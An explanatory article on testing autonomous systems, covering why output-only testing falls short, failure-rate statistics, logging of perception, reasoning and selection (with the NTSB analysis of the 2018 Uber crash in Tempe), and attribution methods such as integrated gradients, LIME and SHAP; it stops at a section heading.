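# Explainable AI and cognitive instrumentation in the test and evaluation of autonomous systems

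## Why testing an autonomous system by its outputs is not enough

Test and evaluation (T&E) is the planned gathering and judging of evidence on whether a system works safely and as required, before and after it enters service. Armed forces and regulators rely on it to decide whether to allow a new machine into use. An autonomous system, such as a driverless car or an undersea survey vehicle, is a machine that interprets its surroundings and chooses its own actions within a task, without continuous human control. Autonomy differs from artificial intelligence (AI). In the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), the department's guidance for its own testers, autonomy means that someone has delegated a task to a machine, and AI is a means of doing the task.

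In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, written for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit research corporation that works for the Pentagon, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) divide the path from sensor readings to action into three stages. Perception turns sensor data, such as photon counts and voltages, into information, for instance that a dog is standing about 12 metres away at a certain bearing. Reasoning draws conclusions from this information, such as that the dog will reach the road before the car has passed. Selection chooses a course of action, here braking. All three stages draw on a world-model, the information about itself and its surroundings that the system maintains and uses to make decisions. Sparrow and colleagues prefer "select" to "decide" for the last stage because the machine makes decisions at every stage. During perception,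 for example, it decides whether a reading indicates an object, and what kind.

The division into three stages is a convenience, and some designs don't separate them clearly. *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?* (Tate, 2019), a conference briefing from the same institute, gives the example of PilotNet, a self-steering system from NVIDIA. Its neural network turns camera images directly into steering commands and keeps no internal representation of the terrain.

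### Where black-box testing runs out

In black-box testing, the tester looks only at inputs and outputs. This is enough for a simple machine such as an anti-lock braking system, which pumps the brakes when the reading from an easily understood sensor crosses a threshold. Engineers can cover the range of that sensor on a test track, and Sparrow and colleagues accept that such systems pose no new problem for testers.

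The Department of Defense lists the conditions that may affect the behaviour of a vehicle navigating itself across country: temperature, precipitation, sun angle, vegetation, the hardness of the ground, pedestrians, wildlife, other vehicles, and the actions of adversaries and teammates. It estimates that these can combine in billions to trillions of ways. Twelve factors with ten settings each already make a trillion combinations, and a computer simulating one per second would need about 32,000 years to run them all. Even this count leaves out the vehicle's internal state, since the same scene can lead to a different action depending on what the software holds in memory. Engineers call this problem state-space explosion.

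Testers have long dealt with large test spaces by sampling them. In design of experiments, a branch of statistics, they pick a modest number of test points that reveal the effect of each factor, then interpolate between them. If a car needs 30 metres to stop at one speed and 40 metres at a slightly higher one, its stopping distance at speeds in between will fall between those two figures. Tate argues that this approach does not carry over to autonomy because testers do not know all the factors and cannot assume that behaviour changes smoothly between test points. A small change in the input may produce a quite different action.

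Random sampling also fails because testers can't draw a representative sample of future missions without knowing how often each situation will arise. Sparrow and colleagues think these frequencies are likely to be unknown for autonomous systems even without an adversary. An adversary makes the problem worse by looking for situations the testers left out.

### How many clean trials a claim of safety needs

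Even a tester who could sample perfectly would need a very large number of trials to detect rare failures, which are the ones that matter here. T&E has usually aimed to establish what a system can do, as Tate observes, but for safety-critical systems the main aim is to confirm what it will not do.

Let a system fail with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen n clean trials would like to state, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below p. She may do so if a system that failed at rate p would have produced such a clean record at most one time in twenty:

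(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3, and for small p the denominator is about −p, so n ≈ 3/p. Showing that a failure occurs less than once in a thousand trials therefore takes about 3,000 trials without one.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to driverless cars, with each mile as a trial. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. With p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, the bound is 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

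That is the best case, in which the cars never kill anyone. If they do, the tester has to estimate a rate, and the relative error shrinks only with the square root of the number of deaths counted. Estimating the rate to within 20 per cent at 95 per cent confidence requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the human rate this means 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years, and longer if the cars are safer than human drivers.

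Testing for more frequent events takes far fewer miles. There were 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, which makes 3/p roughly 4 million miles, and Kalra and Paddock accepted that test driving could establish rates of that order if the cars performed without failure. Real fleets have since driven enough miles for such comparisons. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, now claims 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than an average human driver would have over the same distance in the same cities, a difference of 544 crashes. These are the company's own figures, and they come from cars already in service. They are of little help to an official deciding whether a system should enter service at all, especially if it is a weapon that may see little use before it is needed.

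The bound also rests on assumptions that are hard to meet with autonomous systems. It assumes that p is the same on every trial, so a software update that changes the machine's behaviour weakens the old record as evidence. It also assumes that the trials resemble the conditions the machine will meet in service, so 275 million miles without a failure on dry roads bound the failure rate only for dry roads.

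The Department of Defense fields explosives based on analyses that put the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million, or one in ten million, without running the 3 million or 30 million trials that would prove it. Sparrow and colleagues cite this as a precedent for building a persuasive argument from all the available evidence. But such analyses need a model to work from, and the Department notes that a component that learned its behaviour from data may have no underlying physical model from which to predict its outputs.

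### The right behaviour for the right reasons

On one of his slides, Tate gives the central argument for examining a system's internal workings: "We care about getting the right behavior for the right reasons". He adds that the reasons matter because they extrapolate to situations that nobody will explicitly test.

Whoever certifies an autonomous system needs to know how it will behave in situations outside the test programme, since the programme can cover only a small fraction of them. Black-box tests show only how the system behaved in each tested situation. Predicting its behaviour in a new situation requires a further assumption, usually that similar situations produce similar behaviour, and that assumption is unsafe for autonomous systems. Testers can instead use knowledge of what produced the behaviour. If they know which features of the scene led the system to act, they can ask whether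 those features will be present in the new situation and whether they ought to matter.

The Department of Defense gives the hypothetical example of a driverless vehicle with a vision component that learned to recognise stop signs from training pictures, though nobody can tell exactly how it does so. It might trigger a stop whenever it detects a certain shade of red, whatever the object's shape or orientation. On a test course where the only red objects are stop signs, this vehicle would behave perfectly, and so would one that recognises the sign by its shape and lettering. More runs on the same course would not distinguish them, because both vehicles do the same thing on every run. They would behave differently on a street with a red awning, where the vehicle that relies on colour would brake for no reason, or at a faded sign, which it might drive past.

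Redness here is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but that the system should not rely on. *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018), a survey of the field, mentions image-analysis systems that distinguished American from Russian military equipment by whether the picture was brightly lit. The survey gives no source for the case, so it is better used as an illustration than as evidence.

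Black-box testing would expose the fault if someone painted a stop sign blue, but the tester would first have to suspect that colour mattered. Colour is only one of the things that accompany stop signs in photographs, along with poles and road junctions.

Automated search can help testers decide where to look for failures. The Range Adversarial Planning Tool, from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, uses simulations of the autonomy software to find regions where performance changes steeply, and directs further tests there. This targets the tests much better, but they still measure only outputs. Haugh and colleagues value the tool and note that measurements from inside the software would help to show why performance falls short as well as where.

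Formal methods and run-time monitors are two other ways around the problem, but both have limits. Formal methods prove mathematically that software has a stated property, for example that a weapon cannot fire while its turret is rotating. The proofs work only for properties that somebody can specify and for software of limited size, and a change to the software may invalidate them. Run-time monitors watch a system in service and intervene when it is about to do something bad. But to catch a misreading of the scene before it leads to an action, a monitor needs some view of the software's internal state, so engineers still have to find a way to look inside.

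Tate asserts the argument from right reasons in a briefing and reports no experiment to support it. The two IDA papers of 2018 favour it, but he is an author of both, so the three documents are closer to one opinion than to three. The logic seems sound, but it depends on two conditions. First, the explanation of the machine's reasons must match what actually caused the output, a property researchers call faithfulness. Second, the reasons must stay the same. A network that relies on the shape of a sign at noon might rely on its colour at dusk, and a tester who examined its reasons only at noon would not know. Knowing the reasons lets a tester extrapolate further than outputs alone would, but the tester still needs to check where the extrapolation ends.

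Sparrow and colleagues warn that a system's world-model will typically be nothing like a person's, and that the information most useful to a human on a mission may not be the most important to the machine. The right reasons for a machine's decision may therefore differ from a person's, so testers need a specification of correct internal processing as well as instruments to observe it.

### Measurements and explanations

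Haugh and colleagues use the term cognitive instrumentation for any measurement of the internal states of the software that gives a system its autonomy. They compare it with the gauges engineers fit to hardware to measure temperature, pressure, voltage or torque. Like those gauges, the instrumentation may be used only during testing, or it may stay in the finished product and supply data to a run-time monitor.

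Explainable AI (XAI) methods give people an understandable account of why an AI system produced an output. Conventional software hardly needed them, because a flowchart of the program could serve as the explanation. A network trained by machine learning has no procedural logic for a reader to trace, and Haugh and colleagues compare the way it turns inputs into outputs with a hunch.

Haugh and colleagues argue that cognitive instrumentation is necessary for XAI because a valid explanation must rest on accurate measurements of internal states, but "the measurements themselves are not the explanation". A complete record of a network's state is too complex for anyone to understand, while too small an extract can't support an explanation. Explaining the system therefore requires finding the smallest sufficient set of measurements and using it to build a model that makes sense in human terms. They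 say it takes many tricky steps to get from a table of the weights in layer 17 to the statement that the system seems to recognise cats by their ears and colouring.

The claim of necessity relies on a stricter meaning of XAI than the common one. Some methods called XAI never examine a system's internal states. They vary the inputs, record the outputs and infer which features mattered. By the standard of Haugh and colleagues, that inference would remain a conjecture about the mechanism until someone checked it against the internal states.

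How good an explanation is depends on its purpose, and Haugh and colleagues distinguish four: diagnosis, prediction, bounding and trust. The example of the vehicle that stops for red shows how much these purposes can differ.

Diagnosis is finding out why a system misbehaves so that someone can fix it. The developers of the vehicle would want to know whether the training pictures contained too few red objects other than stop signs, or whether the network discards information about shape. Their explanation can be long and technical. Prediction is forecasting what the system will do in given circumstances. A commander planning a route doesn't need to understand the network's layers to do this, only a reliable rule of thumb such as "it stops for large red objects".

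Bounding means establishing the limits within which the system performs dependably. These limits determine the rules for using the system and where a run-time monitor is essential. The rule of thumb is too weak for this purpose, because whoever sets the limits has to know how red, how large and in what light, and must be confident that no important exception is missing. Trust concerns the people who work alongside the machine, because the team's performance may depend on how well they feel they understand its behaviour. If the vehicle brakes in an empty street, a person inside needs a short explanation immediately.

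An explanation that serves one of these purposes may be useless for another. The last purpose is particularly hazardous because people can feel that they understand a machine when they do not. Testers should want calibrated trust, which matches what the system can do, so that people rely on it when it is right and not when it is wrong. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, addressed all four purposes in its XAI programme and used different measures of success for different purposes.

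### The state of practice

In 2018 Haugh and colleagues wrote that work on cognitive instrumentation was beginning. In September 2025 the Department of Defense was still calling it "an emerging solution". Its guidebook advises programmes to build in tools that record sensor readings, the system's internal representations of its environment and how it reached its decisions, then to vary the test conditions and see how the recorded data change. The guidebook warns that this requires specialised engineering, complicates tests and may produce more data than anyone can handle. It adds that the measurements may not make an AI component understandable, so testers may also need XAI tools.

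The Department of Defense writes in its guidebook that resources for cognitive instrumentation of autonomous systems "are lacking", and instead refers readers to a general survey of XAI from 2019. For run-time assurance, the next method in the guidebook, it names two tools.

The September 2025 text appears to be the current one, though the two records that bear on this are not very reliable. DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, where the Pentagon's acquisition university records major guidance updates, shows no later edition up to April 2026, but it also omits the 2025 edition. In May 2026, the *Autonomous Systems* page of the Department of War (the name the Pentagon now uses) still described the guidebook as under development and due for publication in 2024.

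The Department of Defense identifies fifteen challenges in testing autonomous systems and says that cognitive instrumentation helps to address ten of them, including black-box components, exploitable vulnerabilities and teaming with humans. The ten do not include test adequacy and coverage, the challenge to which Tate's argument is most directly relevant.

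## Recording what the machine perceived, concluded and chose

Cognitive instrumentation is easiest to build when engineers have divided the software into modules that pass readable data to one another, because testers can then record the data passing between them. Testers use these records mainly for diagnosis. Sparrow and colleagues argue that developers need to be able to trace a failure to a particular part of the software to know what to repair.

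### What to log at each stage

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 15 metres per second when a dog appears at the kerb 40 metres ahead. The recorder stores each reading from the camera and the laser range finder with its arrival time. From these readings the perception module produces a list of objects, each with a position, a speed, a class and a confidence score, for instance 0.7 for "dog" and 0.2 for "plastic bag". The software then updates its world-model by extending an existing object's track or starting a new one. The recorder should keep the entry as it stood before and after the update.

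Next, the reasoning module predicts how things will move. It might predict an 80 per cent chance that the dog will step into the lane within two seconds. The selection module draws up plans, such as keeping speed, braking gently or braking hard, and gives each a score that combines the risk of a collision with discomfort and lost time. It picks the plan with the lowest score and sends a command to the brakes. The recorder stores every plan with its score, so that testers can see the rejected alternatives. It also stores the command separately from what the brakes did.

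Testers need a different standard of comparison for each of these records.

| Record | What the tester compares it with |
|---|---|
| Sensor data | Readings from a second, trusted instrument |
| Detected objects and confidence | The objects that were really there |
| World-model before and after each update | A specification of what it should contain at that moment |
| Predicted motions | Where each object went in the following seconds |
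| Candidate plans and costs | The goals of the mission, and the same costs worked out from the true scene |
| Chosen action | The cheapest plan on the list |
| Executed action | Measured speed and steering |

The true state of the scene, which engineers call ground truth, is easy to obtain on a test track, where testers can send a motorised dummy across the road on a known path. On a public road, someone has to reconstruct it from the recordings. A confidence score can't be verified from a single case. Testers have to collect all the objects that the software scored at about 0.7, for example, and calculate the share it classified correctly. If that share is close to 70 per cent, a score of about 0.7 can be read as the probability that a classification is correct.

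The time stamps matter as much as the contents. If the clocks of the camera and the range finder differ by a tenth of a second, a car moving at 15 metres per second will place the same object in two positions 1.5 metres apart. Time stamps also show when a correct result arrived too late to be useful, which is one of the checks Sparrow and colleagues require in a diagnosis of perception.

A tester can find the first false record by reading the records in order. That is a good place to look for the fault, but the error may not have affected the decision. To check, the tester corrects the record, feeds it to the next module and sees whether the decision changes. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), another IDA study, describes a related procedure for testing modular software before anything has gone wrong. Testers inject artificial inputs into each module on its own,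 then into longer and longer chains of modules, working from both ends. They test chains because an error that looks small in one module's output may grow as it passes through the others.

### Telling one fault from another

*Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems* (Tate and Sparrow, 2018) gives the example of a machine that is supposed to alert its human teammates to threats but sometimes doesn't. Its sensors may miss the threat, its perception may misidentify it, its reasoning may judge it unimportant, or its selection may rule out reporting it. All of these faults look the same to the teammates because no warning comes.

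To distinguish flawed perception from poor reasoning, a tester needs the sensor data and the world-model that perception produced from them. If the sensor data contain the threat but the world-model omits it or lists it as a farm vehicle, perception failed. If the entry is correct but the software still rated the threat as unimportant, the fault lies in reasoning. Testers first have to translate the world-model into terms they can compare with the real scene. They also have to know which errors matter. Sparrow and colleagues point out that whether a world-model is adequate depends on the mission, and that contents no later stage uses have no operational value.

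Testers need the system's predictions and its list of candidate plans to tell poor reasoning from a bad choice. Sparrow and colleagues define a bad choice as one that conflicts with the mission's goals despite a complete and correct understanding of the world. If the car in the earlier example predicted that the dog would stay on the kerb, keeping its speed was a sensible choice based on a wrong conclusion. If it predicted that the dog would enter the lane and kept its speed anyway, the choice was bad. The list of plans can then show whether the system left out braking or included it but penalised it too heavily.

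A world-model can also be correct in every entry and still lack the information needed for a good decision. Sparrow and colleagues call such a model incomplete and give the example of a vehicle deciding how to brake. Feedback from the wheels may be enough on most roads, but on ice the vehicle might do much better if it also knew the temperature or the recent weather. The information may also be too coarse. Knowing that it rained in the past week is less useful than knowing that it has been raining for half an hour. Comparing the model with ground truth reveals incorrect entries but not missing ones, so when the vehicle brakes badly and all the entries are right, testers have to add information experimentally and see whether the braking improves. They should do this early in development because the remedy may be an additional sensor.

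The two causes of failure that are hardest to tell apart are a bad algorithm and bad training data. Sparrow and colleagues describe a classifier whose training pictures of cats showed only house cats and tigers. It will probably do badly on cougars, even though its design and code contain no errors. Testers could find the cause in the training pictures and their labels, but no log of the machine in operation contains these. Rare events are harder still, because developers often have only a few examples and repeat them in the training set. The examples they hold back for checking then look much like the ones the system learned from, so testers can learn little from good results. Developers may have to train several algorithms on several samples to find out whether the algorithm or the data is at fault. The Department of Defense writes in its guidebook that instrumentation embedded in the system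 allows testers to distinguish coding errors, inadequate algorithms, insufficient training data and hardware problems. That seems optimistic for algorithms and training data unless the testers also have the developer's training records.

Finding a fault doesn't guarantee that engineers can fix it. Sparrow and colleagues use the example of a radar that detects targets by their motion. It should detect fast-moving targets easily, so if it misses them, the implementation is faulty and engineers can repair it without making performance worse elsewhere. With slow targets, wind can set off false alarms even when the radar works properly, and raising the detection threshold to suppress them makes the radar miss more real targets. Engineers may have no way to make a stationary target distinguishable from its background. Diagnosis includes working out which of these cases applies.

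### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own experimental driving software, eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar, which measures distance by laser. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

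Sparrow and colleagues published their paper three months later. They had only news reports to go on, and listed several possible explanations. The car's perception system might have misclassified the woman as a harmless object, such as a plastic bag, or misjudged her position relative to the road. Its reasoning system might have predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Or the car might have detected the hazard but left the response to the driver, because its software produced so many false alarms. They stressed that this was speculation, and that settling it would require knowledge of the car's world-model before, during and after the crash.

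The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained most of that knowledge from the car's log. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), first explains how the software worked. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the object's earlier positions and the usual goal of its class, such as continuing along a traffic lane. It assigned no goal to "other" objects and treated them as stationary. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians unless they were near a crosswalk, though it could project their motion if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Whenever it changed an object's class, it disregarded the object's earlier positions.

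The table follows the log through the last seconds.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; outside the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the left lane | None |
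| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering plan no longer possible; software withholds braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm sounds; plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel |

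The woman was crossing the road throughout, but the software discarded the evidence of her movement each time it reclassified her. When it kept the same class for two readings in a row, it assigned her the goal of a vehicle or a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the next lane.

The delay in braking was deliberate. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require the car to decelerate at more than 7 m/s², or its deceleration to increase by more than 5 m/s² each second. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to act. If braking within those limits could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently, but did not brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber told investigators it had added the delay out of concern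 that false detections would trigger extreme manoeuvres.

The recorded speeds allow a rough calculation of when the car could still have stopped. Under Uber's limits, it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. Starting from 20 metres per second, it would have covered about 26 metres in that time and slowed to 15 metres per second. Stopping from there would have taken another 15²/(2 × 7) ≈ 16 metres, or 42 metres in total. The car was about 47 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact, so a correct prediction then would have left just enough room to stop, ignoring any brake delay, and the situation would not yet have counted as an emergency. When the software detected the danger, about 22 metres remained.

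With the log, investigators could check each explanation Sparrow and colleagues had listed. The software did misidentify the woman, though as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and it kept tracking her until the crash. The NTSB reports no error in where the sensors placed her. The software's reasoning also failed, but it never predicted that she would clear the road in time. It expected her to stand still or move along the next lane. Because of concern about false alarms, the car also left the response to the operator, but this applied only in the last 1.2 seconds. The crash therefore involved faults in perception, reasoning and the choice of response, and the log shows their order. The world-model was incorrect because it held the wrong class for the woman, and incomplete because it had no place for positions recorded under an earlier class or for the goal of crossing a road away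 from a crosswalk.

An outside observer could easily have reached other conclusions. The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away, but she becomes visible on the video from the forward-facing cameras only about two seconds before impact. Someone who saw only the video might think the car had little chance of detecting her. As it approached, the car slowed from about 45 to 40 miles per hour for a right turn on its planned route, which someone watching from the pavement might have taken for a reaction to the woman.

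Investigators had no independent check on the classifications. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, Uber supplied both the summary of the data and the playback from which investigators built the timeline. Investigators found the car's recorded motion consistent with data from Volvo's own control modules, but those modules held only 8 to 15 seconds of data from around the impact. Volvo's collision-avoidance system, which Uber had switched off, recorded nothing.

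The log also did not show why the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to the absence of a crosswalk in one passage and to the general difficulty of identifying objects in another. An investigator would also have needed the classifier's training records to determine whether the algorithm or its training data was at fault.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed and to allow for people crossing anywhere. It also removed the one-second pause. It then ran the sensor data from the crash through a version from September 2018 and reported that the car would have identified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Recorded sensor data make this kind of replay possible, but Uber ran it itself. The new version also contained other changes, so the replay could not show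 which change made the difference. Uber would have had to rerun the data with one change at a time to find out.

The NTSB gave the probable cause of the crash as the operator's failure to watch the road. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log contained no input from her in the last 19 minutes, and her phone records showed that it had been streaming a video throughout the trip. Sparrow and colleagues had argued that diagnosing a human-machine team requires observing both the human and the machine, and investigators with only the driving software's log would have missed the main finding.

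Uber might have found the fault before the accident. Its fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators reported that they sometimes met people crossing away from a crosswalk. Searching the logs of those encounters for objects that kept changing class could have revealed the lost positions.

### Building the recorder into the machine

Uber recorded its test drives because its developers used the recordings to improve the software. Porter and colleagues want the Pentagon to require a recorder in virtually every system with AI or autonomy. They call it a built-in infrastructure for recording data, or BIRD.

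They expect autonomous systems to behave unexpectedly however carefully engineers design them. After an unexpected failure, testers have to find out whether a generally sound decision process met an unusual case or whether the process itself is bad, in which case they can expect more failures. Surprising successes need the same scrutiny, because the system's choice may have been brilliant or just lucky.

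Testers need at least a record of the inputs and the resulting behaviour, but Porter and colleagues think that people can't supply even this, because it takes too much work and human descriptions are too coarse. An observer might write "dog at kerb, wet road" for two scenes that differ in many thousands of pixel values. Software that always responds the same way to the same pixels may brake in one scene and drive on in the other, so its behaviour will look random from the observer's notes. People can't observe intermediate results, such as the contents of the world-model, at all. Porter and colleagues conclude that systems have to record data about themselves.

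Besides the recorder inside the machine, a BIRD needs a secure way to collect, transmit and store the data, which Porter and colleagues want programmes to plan from the start. The set of recorded variables should be adjustable. Early in testing, when nobody knows which variables matter, testers may have to record everything. They can later settle on a core set for machines in service and widen it again after an update or a mishap.

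With such a pipeline, developers could collect data from exercises and real missions as well as formal tests. They could also use the data to retrain a whole fleet at intervals, which would keep individual machines from diverging. The same connections could feed artificial inputs to the machine, so that it could safely take part in a training exercise with simulated opponents. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with access to the pipeline might use the data to partly reconstruct how the system makes decisions, or alter the data to corrupt its training or evaluation.

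The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends recording what the machine perceived, concluded and chose, but it is not a directive. Porter and colleagues had argued that the easiest way to get recorders built was to include them in a programme's formal requirements.

### Costs, closed software and unreadable networks

Raw sensor data take up most of the storage. If each of the eleven cameras on Uber's car had delivered thirty uncompressed two-megapixel colour images per second, together they would have produced about 2 gigabytes per second, or 7 terabytes per hour. A list of a hundred objects with 200 bytes for each, updated ten times a second, takes up less than 1 gigabyte per hour. But if testers keep only the list, nobody can rerun the perception module on the sensor data, as Uber did after the crash, or check whether an object missing from the list was present in the images.

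Recording can also change the behaviour that testers want to observe. In its guidance on run-time monitors, the Department of Defense warns that observing a running system usually slows it somewhat. A recorder that shares a processor with the driving software would have the same effect. At 20 metres per second, a 50-millisecond delay in braking adds a metre of travel. If engineers remove the recorder after testing, the machine's timing in service will differ slightly from its timing in the tests. They can avoid this by leaving the recorder in place or giving it its own processor. However, military systems often have tight limits on space, weight and power, which Sparrow and colleagues expect to restrict instrumentation at times. The recorder may even affect control of the vehicle directly, as in Uber's car, where a fault in data recording could cause the driving software to disengage suddenly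 and hand over to the operator.

Ownership can be a greater obstacle to instrumentation than engineering. Porter and colleagues write that, to protect their algorithms, the programmes they had dealt with refused to tell testers how their systems made decisions or to let anyone instrument them. The software was therefore a black box to testers, even though its developers understood it well. Tate and Sparrow explain that a vendor may see instrumentation as an attempt to acquire intellectual property that the government did not pay for, or as a risk that its trade secrets will leak.

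Porter and colleagues want the Pentagon to secure rights to the decision software and the data it generates. They admit that this runs against the developers' interests and that the Pentagon has historically lost such disputes. They still consider it essential, because the alternatives are to test exhaustively, which is impossible, or to accept an unknown amount of risk. They don't name the programmes or say how many there were, so it is hard to judge how common the refusals are. A narrower right might be enough for some purposes. A tester who can read the data passing between modules can tell which one is faulty without seeing its code, but would usually need more to work out why it failed.

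All of this requires junctions with readable data. An end-to-end network such as the steering system PilotNet has none between its input and output. Engineers can record the activity of every unit, but Porter and colleagues point out that nobody knows in advance which units or layers matter for the result, or how. Researchers have trained small models, called probes, to try to recover some of the missing information from this activity.

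Porter and colleagues recommend that the Pentagon consider modular designs in which each module has inputs and outputs that people can read, even if a neural network does the processing inside. Testers can then record the data passing between modules, and designers can still use learned components, which typically perform better than software built entirely from explicit rules. But the processing within each module remains as hard to read as before, so a log can show that a module misclassified a pedestrian without showing which features of the image led it to do so.

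## Attribution methods and the tests of their faithfulness

Attribution methods score each input feature by how much it contributed to an output. Testers can use them to find out which parts of an image led a perception module to misclassify a pedestrian. When the features are pixels, software can colour the image by score to produce a saliency map, or heat map.

Testers need the scores to be faithful to what caused the output, but a heat map can be convincing without being faithful. If a network labels a picture "dog", most people will accept a map that highlights the dog as an explanation, even though a program that traces outlines without using the network would highlight the dog too. Because nobody can tell whether a map is faithful by looking at it, researchers have devised tests that don't depend on its appearance.

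### Scores from gradients

Let S(x) be a network's score for some class, such as "stop sign", when its input is x. A gradient map gives feature i the score

∂S/∂xᵢ

Gradient attribution scores each input feature by the rate at which the class score changes when that feature changes slightly. For a linear model S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the attribution scores are the weights w₁ and w₂ whatever the input, but in a neural network they vary with the input.

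Gradients mislead where the class score has levelled off. Suppose that a detector's score rises with the redness r of a sign until r = 1 and then stays at 1, so that S = min(r, 1). For a sign with r = 2 the gradient is zero, although redness is the only thing the detector uses. *Integrated gradients*, a method that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, deals with this by adding up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x̄ to the input. The baseline stands for the absence of any features, and for images it could be a black picture:

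IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of zero redness, the gradient in the example is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so redness gets a score of 2 × ½ = 1, which equals S(2) − S(0). The scores always add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline, a property called completeness.

Because the attribution is multiplied by (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ), a pixel that equals the baseline scores zero, however much the network relies on it. With a black baseline, the black pixels of a pedestrian's coat at night receive zero attribution for the detection.

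Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also divides up the output, but works backwards through the network one layer at a time. Each unit j hands its relevance Rⱼ down to the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions zᵢⱼ:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

The process starts from the network's output and ends with pixel scores that add up to that output.

Grad-CAM, from the paper *Grad-CAM* (2016), produces a coarser map. The last convolutional layer of an image network holds a stack of small grids A¹, A², and so on, each recording where in the picture a certain learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over the Z cells of each grid to get a weight for that grid, then adds up the weighted grids and discards negative values:

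αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂S/∂Aᵏ(u, v)

map(u, v) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ(u, v))

Software then enlarges the resulting map to the size of the picture. The map shows a region that mattered for the class but doesn't pick out individual pixels.

### Scores from altered inputs

Gradient methods need access to the network's internals. A tester whose vendor allows only queries can instead alter the input and watch the output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME makes many altered copies x′ of an input x, for instance by deleting words from a text, and records the model's output f(x′) for each. It then fits a simple model g, usually linear, by minimising

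Σ [f(x′) − g(x′)]² πₓ(x′) + Ω(g)

The weight πₓ(x′) is larger for copies closer to the original, and the penalty Ω(g) counts the features that g uses. The fitted g is a local surrogate, a simple model that approximates the complex one near one input, and its coefficients are the attribution.

*A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) repeats an example in which a random forest of 500 decision trees classified newsgroup posts as being about Christianity or atheism. The model got 92.4 per cent of the test posts right, but LIME's scores showed that it relied on a quirk of the dataset that wouldn't help it classify other texts on the two subjects.

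SHAP borrows its scores from game theory, where the Shapley value is a way of dividing a team's winnings among its members. Write v(T) for the model's output when only the features in the set T are present. With n features in all, feature i gets

φᵢ = Σ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! × [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)]

where the sum runs over every set T that leaves out i. In words, the tester adds the features one at a time, notes how much the output changes when feature i arrives, and averages that change over all possible orders of arrival.

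A stop-sign detector that uses two features, colour and shape, might score 0.1 with neither, 0.3 with shape only, 0.8 with colour only and 0.9 with both. The two features can be added in either order.

| Order of arrival | Added by colour | Added by shape |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, then shape | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 |
| Shape, then colour | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.15 |

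The two averages add up to 0.8, the difference between the score with both features and the score with neither. The average for colour is more than four times the average for shape, which reveals the shortcut.

To test a sign "without colour", the tester could repaint it grey or give it colours taken from other pictures, and the scores may depend on the choice. SHAP software usually fills in missing features with values from a background sample of data. The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature, so twenty features require about a million outputs. Programs therefore estimate the scores from a sample of sets, and for images they block out whole groups of pixels. One version, Kernel SHAP, solves the same fitting problem as LIME but takes its weights from game theory.

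### Shifting the pixels that PilotNet relied on

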